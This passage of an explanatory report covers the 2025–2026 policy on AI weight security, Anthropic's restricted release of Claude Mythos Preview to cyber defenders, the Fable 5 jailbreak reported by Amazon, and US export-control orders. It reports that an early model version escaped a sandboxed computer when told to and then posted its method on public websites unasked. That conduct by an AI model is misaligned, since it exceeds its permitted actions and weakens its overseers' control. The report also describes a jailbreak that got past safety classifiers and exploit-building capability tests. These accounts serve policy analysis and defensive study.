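The rule exempted any model with published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since a foreign government had no need to steal them when it could download a better model. Oddly, this meant that a company needed a licence to store a powerful model in a badly guarded building abroad, but not to post the same model on the internet. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and no open model had yet reached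 the threshold.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These complaints were mainly about the controls on chips, but the control on weights ended too. In June 2026, the government issued an order that again applied export law to AI models.

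### Proposals for national and international facilities

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Nevo set out a government programme to make SL5 possible. He argued that companies would not do this alone, because most of the harm from a foreign state stealing or sabotaging a model would fall on other people, and because a company that spent heavily on security would fall behind competitors that did not.

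The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years. The Defense and Energy Departments, together with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would study whether such a data centre is feasible. Either Defense or Energy would then build small prototypes that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, a prototype could also secure a model that was found to be dangerous only after its developer had trained it. Full-sized facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help to run them, as contractors do at the national laboratories.

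Other agencies would develop safer chips and software and improve staff vetting. Every three months, a team led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with the methods of a hostile state, including zero-days and physical break-ins. These tests might be the most useful part of the plan, because their results would replace some of RAND's guesses.

Nevo wanted the country to have the option of using these facilities, and left open whether the government should later require their use, pay for it or leave it to companies. That makes the plan easier to accept, but it leaves his second problem unsolved. A company that fears falling behind has little reason to move into a more expensive building where work is slower if its competitors don't.

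*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed a single, highly secure international laboratory as the only place in the world where anyone could develop the most advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else, ending the competition to develop these systems. Companies could continue to build narrower ones.

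Security is only part of MAGIC's purpose. The proposal mainly addresses the risk that a general-purpose system would escape human control, and its ban would also stop careless developers whose work no spy would try to steal. But it does not try to show that states would agree to the plan, or to explain how they would enforce the ban. A single laboratory would also be the most valuable target in the world for spies, and staff from rival countries would work there. Vetting them would be much harder than vetting staff under the SL5 draft, which does not yet settle how to screen people who aren't American citizens.

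### Cost, slower research and lost customers

Tens of billions of dollars is a lot to spend on an option that may go unused. Nevo argues that a secure data centre takes years to build, so a government that waits for a dangerous model will have nowhere to put it. His prototypes would limit the waste, since the government could learn from them before paying for anything larger. The argument depends on how likely such models are to appear and how long they would stay ahead of the open ones. RAND itself pointed out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it.

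Confinement would also slow research, and RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would do so. Under the SL5 draft, engineers would have to wait for testing and approval before changing how a model runs in the enclave. The draft tries to limit the delays by letting researchers experiment freely outside the enclaves. That should help with much everyday work, but less with training, because the one-facility rule could prevent a company from combining its data centres.

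Keeping model weights in a secure facility still leaves a company's methods exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that methods are harder to protect than weights, because an important idea can leak in a short conversation or from a screen that someone glimpses on a train. At the highest levels of security, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication and divide them into groups that each know only part of the work. Many researchers came from universities and are used to discussing their ideas, so the company could lose some of its best people under these restrictions.

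Better methods also limit how long confinement is useful. According to the same report, improvements in algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a model that cost $800 million in computing today would cost about $100 million in two years. A rival that couldn't steal the model could then train its own. Confinement would still have delayed the rival by two years, which is much more valuable if defenders use the time to prepare.

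The loss of customers is the hardest objection to answer. RAND's version of SL5 made an exception for models in production use, but RAND also thought existing products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The SL5 draft resolves this conflict by ruling out any public connection. A company could keep its strongest model inside and sell a weaker one, as the draft allows, but customers would lose whatever only the strongest model could do. Those customers might include hospitals, and software companies trying to fix flaws in their own products before criminals find them.

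Outside researchers would lose access too, which matters to people who fear misuse by the company as much as theft. A closed facility with vetted staff would make it easier for a company to gather power unnoticed, as Stix and her co-authors feared. Nevo's government teams would test whether someone could steal the model, but would not check what the company was doing with it. Independent examiners could work inside the facility under the same vetting, if the company or a law let them in and allowed them to report what they found.

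## Claude Mythos Preview: release to selected defenders only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but did not release it to the public. About 50 organisations could use it, and only for defensive security work. Anthropic designed the restriction to prevent misuse by customers. The fear was that anyone with an account could search common software for unknown flaws and then build exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Because the restriction was aimed at customers, it did little to prevent theft of the model's weights. The approved organisations reached the model over the internet, which the SL5 draft would rule out.

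Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report, attributes the decision largely to these hacking skills. Anthropic thought the model changed the risk from chemical and biological weapons very little. According to a footnote, the company's safety policy did not require the restriction, so Anthropic could decide for itself when to end it.

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests done for Anthropic. The same improvements made the model better at repairing software. Anthropic therefore could not easily sell the useful skills without the hacking skill, but it also had a reason to let some people use the model straight away.

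### Evidence from Anthropic and the British government

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's researchers used the model to look for zero-days in widely used programs. They reported thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be difficult to exploit.

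A thousand search runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. RAND assumes that a lone professional hacker has less than $20,000 to spend and that a criminal syndicate has far more.

An attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into a working exploit. Anthropic tested its models' ability to do this on Mozilla's Firefox browser, using flaws that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 and Mozilla had fixed in version 148. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits against the old version twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

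According to the system card, researchers gave the model 50 groups of crashes to start from and five attempts at each. It succeeded fully in 72% of these 250 trials. It attacked only one component of Firefox, which ran without the sandbox and other defences that protect real users. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and it exploited four different flaws across both versions of the test. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

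The contrast between 181 and 2, which many news reports repeated, exaggerates the gap because the two figures come from different runs. *Overview*, a summary of the card by hugobowne, reports that Mythos Preview scored 84% on the formal test, counting partial control, which is still more than five times Opus 4.6's 15.2%.

Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. Although this is an anecdote, it bears directly on the release decision, because a model that does both halves of an attack overnight greatly enlarges Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use work they could not have produced.

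All these results came from the company selling the model, but the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, ran its own tests. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

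The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended businesses once inside their networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Other outside testers found that the model could not discover a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, according to the system card.

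In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the version AISI tested in April. It also completed a second simulation, aimed at industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed every time. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain some of the rise from 3 to 6, but probably not the second result as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

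The system card also reports behaviour that vetting customers could not have prevented. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic saw no severe incidents of this kind with the final version and rated the overall risk from the model's own behaviour as very low, though higher than for its earlier models. It had also run its first 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely on 24 February. Employees had been working with Mythos Preview for six weeks by the time outsiders heard of it.

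### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and named 11 partners (*Project Glasswing*, 2026): Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

Partners had to accept terms that limited them to cybersecurity. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs, protect their computers, and stage practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic monitored their requests for three kinds of use: those that were almost never legitimate, such as writing a computer worm; exploit development, which was sometimes legitimate but could do great harm; and searching for flaws, which was usually harmless. The monitoring did not block partners'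 requests, because defenders need to do most of these things themselves. This made the choice of partners very important. Someone who got hold of a partner's account might have set off an alert, but no filter would have stopped the request.

Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in free use. At the cost of the OpenBSD search, that would pay for roughly 5,000 searches of the same size. Once the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

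A partner that found a flaw in its own product could fix it directly. Open-source software took longer, because Anthropic was searching code that belonged to other people, many of them volunteers. The model first produced a list of possible flaws. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, then tried to reproduce each one, reassessed how serious it was, and checked that nobody had already fixed it. If the flaw was real, they sent a report to the software's maintainers, who had to write and release a fix that users then had to install. Anthropic normally gave the maintainers 90 days before it would publish the details, with up to 45 more in some cases.

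Some maintainers asked for the findings straight away, without the outside check, and this became the usual route. By 2 November, 3,225 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports had gone directly to maintainers, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic warned that these could include false alarms. Reporting directly was faster, but it left busy volunteers to check the findings.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. They included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies, which were mostly missing from the first group. Many of the others were suppliers whose code many organisations depend on. Anthropic looked for partners where a successful attack would be catastrophic, and estimated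 that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a "head start", as its *Claude Project Glasswing* page puts it. To explain why, Carlini and colleagues compared AI with an earlier technique, feeding software random input to find bugs. When programmers began doing this, people worried that attackers would gain most from it. Attackers did use it, but it is now a standard tool for defenders. The researchers expected AI to follow the same course eventually, because developers will be able to remove flaws before they release new code. They saw the danger in the years before that, while the world still runs on old code full of flaws that a new model can find.

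On this view, the restriction only had to last until the most important software was safer. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. AISI similarly described the time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on defenders using that time to repair flaws, because attackers can still exploit a flaw Anthropic has found until someone fixes it.

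In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many fixes as usual into one release. The report did not include the total number of these high and critical flaws that partners had fixed.

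The figures for open-source software are more detailed and less encouraging.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Around the end of August | 26,153 | About 2,600 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

These counts cover flaws of every severity and include some that other Claude models found. Between May and November, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day and learned of about three fixes a day. At that rate of fixes, fixing everything it had already reported would take nearly four years.

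That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic misses some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them, and many of the reported flaws are minor. But by 22 May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had reported many of the 530 only recently, and serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

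Most of the delay came from a shortage of people. Anthropic's customers had a much easier time fixing code they owned, and used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company can assign its own programmers to a problem, while an open-source project often has to wait until a volunteer has time. Given this shortage, $4 million in donations looks small beside $100 million in free use of a model that finds still more flaws.

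Releasing the model to everyone in April would not have solved this problem. Maintainers would have received at least as many reports, and attackers would have had the same tool. The low number of fixes is a better reason to pay people to repair open-source code, or to delay the release longer. With so few flaws fixed, Anthropic also now holds a list of thousands of unrepaired ones that any intelligence agency would like to steal.

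### Doubts about the numbers

Two critics doubted Anthropic's figures. Schneier (2026), who had signed Mozilla's statement on openness in 2023, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it strange that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public record of individual findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The record listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. The record also contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones.

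Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws, since publishing them would show attackers where to look. So that its claims could be checked later, it published a code computed from the description of each finding, which will match only if the description hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the code, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

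Outsiders have since checked some of this. By April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. In May, reviewers checked a larger sample of 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical. Garrity compared the model's ratings with the maintainers', where both existed, and found that the model had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, against 51.3% for the maintainers. The flaws the model reports are therefore usually real, but it tends to exaggerate their severity. Anthropic took account of this in May when it estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws listed as serious would prove to be so.

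The accusation of marketing was not new, and readers quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* recalled GPT-2. One suspected that the model was too expensive to offer widely. Simon Willison (2026) agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but he thought the caution was justified this time. He looked up the OpenBSD fix in the project's public records and confirmed that the code around it was 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who had noticed a sudden rise in good AI-written bug reports before the announcement.

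Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic could point to specific software flaws, some of which the programs' owners had already fixed. The blogger Zvi drew the same contrast in *Claude Mythos*. This evidence makes the fear behind the 2026 restriction much better supported, though the publicity was still valuable to Anthropic.

### Whether smaller models could do the same

A more serious objection was that withholding Mythos Preview achieved little because other models could already find the same flaws. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, argued this within days. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, his company gave small, cheap open-weight models the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and the models recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that security depends more on the system built around a model than on the model itself. AISLE sells such a system, so Fort had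 a commercial interest in that conclusion.

AISLE's test was easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced. In the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critic pointed out that AISLE had given the small models short extracts of code and hints. Recognising a flaw in twenty lines is far easier than finding those lines among millions. Fort replied in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's full system had found three more flaws in the operating system FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching there. That is better evidence, because nobody had told the system where to look. It shows that Anthropic's search had missed flaws that a rival could find, but three flaws are too few to show which system is better overall.

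According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, a second group reproduced some of the findings with public models. Both groups acknowledged that Mythos Preview might still be better at building exploits.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried to settle the matter by separating the two skills. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, into a single score for each model. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests so easy that both models scored close to full marks.

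Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had just received a great deal of free computing to search for flaws, and an older model might have found many of the same ones with the same amount of computing. The clearest counterexample was curl, whose developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview produced five findings there, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better than the tools he had used before. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this area were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

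This helps the critics less than it first appears, because Anthropic restricted the model largely over exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The independent evidence for a large improvement is also strongest for this ability. However, if cheap models can find many of the flaws, skilled attackers can use them now and write the exploits themselves. The restriction would then mainly stop the many people who lack that skill. That is worth something, but it would not give defenders much of a lead over a foreign intelligence agency.

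### Defenders left outside

Restricting the model to a few organisations also left nearly every defender without it. All 11 named partners were American, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. A bank in Nairobi or a water company in Portugal faced the same attackers in April but could not use the tool its larger American counterparts were using. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced tools like this one, but it had admitted about 200 after the expansion.

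The main reply is that excluded organisations still benefit. The bank in Nairobi probably runs Windows and Linux, so it becomes safer when Microsoft and the Linux developers fix them. This is also the best justification for choosing partners by how many people depend on their code. But the bank benefits only if it installs the updates promptly, and the benefit doesn't extend to old equipment or to software the bank wrote for itself. One commenter quoted by InfoQ estimated that hundreds of millions of small devices cannot easily be updated and will run faulty software more or less forever.

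Small organisations had the weakest claim to access under Anthropic's criterion, although criminals do attack them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that at least one in five cyber incidents the previous year had hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, but mainly argued that such companies can protect themselves without the most advanced models. AISI similarly recommended ordinary measures such as installing updates, controlling who can log in and keeping records. Defenders can also search their own code with public models. If Epoch AI is right that public models were already good at finding flaws, excluded defenders lost less than the publicity implied.

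Project Glasswing existed partly for the benefit of open-source maintainers, and they could apply for access through a separate scheme. But most of them experienced the project as a stream of reports from a model that others were running. Stenberg was already spending hours a day on AI-written reports before the project began, work he described as "intense".

Selection also affected competition, because early access could help CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, against smaller rivals that Anthropic had not chosen. OpenAI's partners in 2019 had been universities, which had no products to sell. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work, which would at least take the choice of partners away from a company that also wants them as customers.

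On 6 October Anthropic launched a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, which qualifying security professionals can apply for. Existing Glasswing members will move to the level called Specialized Access. All three levels include the company's most capable models, with filters that block less than those on its public products. Applicants no longer have to maintain software that 100 million people rely on, but Anthropic must still approve them.

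### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic never meant to withhold models this capable from the public permanently. In April it planned to first test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model. On later public models with strong hacking skills, it intended to block clearly malicious requests and most requests to build exploits. Because that would also block some legitimate security work, it needed a separate version for people it had vetted.

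On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi called Fable 5 the best publicly available model, though slower and more expensive than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was a modest advance on Mythos Preview. In one set of simulated attacks, it completed 36.7% of attempts, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

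The timing is hard to explain from Anthropic's public statements. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Fable 5 came out a week later. The safeguards may have been almost finished on 2 June, but no law required anyone outside the company to agree that they were. If they were weaker than Anthropic believed, a good jailbreak would give the public much of what the company had withheld in April, when maintainers had still fixed only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Later in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models.

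## The US government's limits on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order did not require a shutdown, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. According to an article by lawyers on the legal news site Mondaq, the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models.

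Two weeks later OpenAI limited a new model, GPT-5.6, because officials had asked it to. No law required OpenAI to agree. The government had just announced a review system that it called voluntary, but the order against Anthropic made many people doubt that it was.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The restriction covered foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's employees. Export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

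Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but it can't distinguish an Indian engineer in Seattle from an American one next door. Business accounts are even harder to check, because a customer may have thousands of employees or may build the model into a product whose users Anthropic never deals with. Anthropic could ask people for passports, as banks do, but it could not have done this in 90 minutes. It later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality.

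On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter restoring access to Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could also use it, as could Anthropic's. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than the safeguards on the public model.

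The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still talking with officials about when the rest of its Project Glasswing partners, including those abroad, could use Mythos 5.

### The jailbreak that Amazon reported

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

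Anthropic and the government seem to have understood this discovery differently. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, cited public reports that the method unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding zero-days and writing working exploits. Anthropic maintained that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work. When the company repeated the test on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

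If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Officials could also have reasonably worried that a jailbreak that works on an easy request might, with some changes, work on a dangerous one. Anthropic's test didn't address that possibility, and nobody could rule it out on 12 June.

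Anthropic's answer to that worry depends on its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block it when it looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too, leaving a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor, though it also thought that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

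Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it reported blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's account could find the same flaws. The fix therefore satisfied the government but took little away from would-be attackers, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the method gave them little to begin with.

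Restricting access by nationality was also a poor way to deal with a jailbreak, because an American criminal can type the same prompt as a foreign one, and a foreign spy can borrow an American's account. The Fable 5 jailbreak gave officials no new reason to restrict Mythos 5, whose approved users already worked with fewer safeguards. Restricting foreigners makes more sense as a way to keep a rival state from using the model, but then the jailbreak is irrelevant. Officials most likely wanted the public model withdrawn quickly and used export law because it was the tool they had.

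### What Anthropic agreed to

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government. It did not describe them as conditions for lifting the order, and some extended work it was already doing.

Anthropic would give officials early access to models that go beyond existing ones in areas relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards. Its staff would help officials test both. It would tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and share its misuse reports with them before publication. It would also set up teams and provide computing for joint research, and work with other companies on a shared voluntary standard for security and testing.

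Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5 before its release, but this did not prevent the June order. Anthropic's proposal for grading jailbreaks might have been more useful. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on four things: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's method would presumably have scored very low on the first. If the scale had been agreed by 12 June, officials could have consulted it as well as the report.

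Anthropic called the outcome a "constructive resolution" but objected to how the government had reached it. It wanted a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases, set down in regulation and applied equally to all leading developers. Defenders had lost Mythos 5 without warning, and they could not rely on a tool that the government could remove in an afternoon with one letter. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the department that issued the order, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

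### Two provisions of export law

The June letter to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first publishing a general rule. The department had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. It based the letter to Anthropic on two provisions.

The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

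Both provisions depend on the company exporting something. When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, the model stays on a server and only the summary crosses the border. In advisory opinions on similar services in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department held that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export, as long as the user receives no source code or controlled technology. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict remote use of models either.

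The department was now treating remote access as an export, and Mayer Brown's lawyers cited a bill in Congress as evidence that it lacked the power to do so. The Remote Access Security Act would authorise the department to control remote access to restricted items, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The bill suggests that the department lacked the power but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that may already exist.

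A second difficulty is identifying the controlled item. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, such as the plans for a jet engine. The letter did not identify what Fable 5 was needed to develop, produce or use. The government's best reply may be that some of the model's answers would themselves be dangerous information. A working exploit sent to a foreign intelligence service is much closer to weapon plans than a contract summary is. But that would justify controls on those answers, and the letter covered all of the model's answers.

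It also required Anthropic to get a licence for all foreigners, including Canadians, although the second provision is about particular countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but they could find no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Companies usually bring such challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or unauthorised. Legion mostly can't rely on that act, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from its provisions on court review. Legion must instead show that the department acted entirely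 outside the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder. The government could also argue that the case has been pointless since 30 June, and Legion could reply that Lutnick remains free to send another letter.

### Encryption code and the right to publish

A dispute that began in the early 1990s led American courts to consider whether export law can restrict computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and told him he needed an export licence because foreigners might read what he published. He sued in 1995.

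In the case usually called *Bernstein v. United States*, a trial judge held that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals court agreed. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so making Bernstein get permission to publish was a prior restraint, a limit imposed before anyone has spoken, which courts seldom allow. The judges objected especially to the licensing procedure, which gave officials no clear criteria or firm deadline and gave applicants no way to challenge a refusal in court.

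The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew the 1999 decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place. The original judges had also stressed that they were not treating all software as speech.

*Bernstein* would most help a developer who wanted to publish something people can read. Anthropic was not publishing Fable 5. Even if it had released the weights, a court might have compared those trillion numbers to machine code, which a computer can run but a person can't understand by looking at it. A developer of open models could answer that researchers study weights to learn how a model works, but no court had to decide that question in June.

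Anthropic's users might have had a better First Amendment claim than Anthropic. They ask questions and get text back, and the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information as well as publish it. Foreigners living in the United States can rely on the First Amendment, though people abroad generally can't. The government would reply that it was concerned with what the model can do to other people's computers, and courts give officials more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

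The criticism of procedure in *Bernstein* fits the Anthropic case best. A single letter took effect at once, with no published standard for deciding who would get a licence. If a court treated access to a model as speech, the letter would probably be harder to defend than a narrower order with reasons, a time limit and a quick hearing.

Anthropic might also have claimed retaliation. It was already in court against the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it tried to restrict military uses of its models. Ten days before the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had warned of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration", a comment quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. But a company alleging retaliation has to show that officials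 acted because of its views, and officials could point to Amazon's report as another explanation. Anthropic cooperated instead of challenging the order in court, so no judge considered any of its possible claims.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman began his post about the restriction with the words "Bad news". OpenAI said officials had requested the restriction after seeing what the model could do.

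OpenAI did not want the arrangement to become the norm. It called the preview a "short-term step" and the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI's delay was shorter than Anthropic's and did less damage, because nobody lost a tool they were already using. It also left even less for a court to examine, because OpenAI had agreed to a request, while Anthropic had received a signed letter that cited provisions of law.

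It is hard to know how free OpenAI was to refuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat that OpenAI must have noticed. The timing makes that plausible, but OpenAI already restricted some of its cybersecurity tools by choice, so it may have thought a two-week preview reasonable anyway. The Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that officials can violate the First Amendment by using informal threats to suppress speech, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government has little reason to sue over a two-week preview.

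### Executive Order 14409

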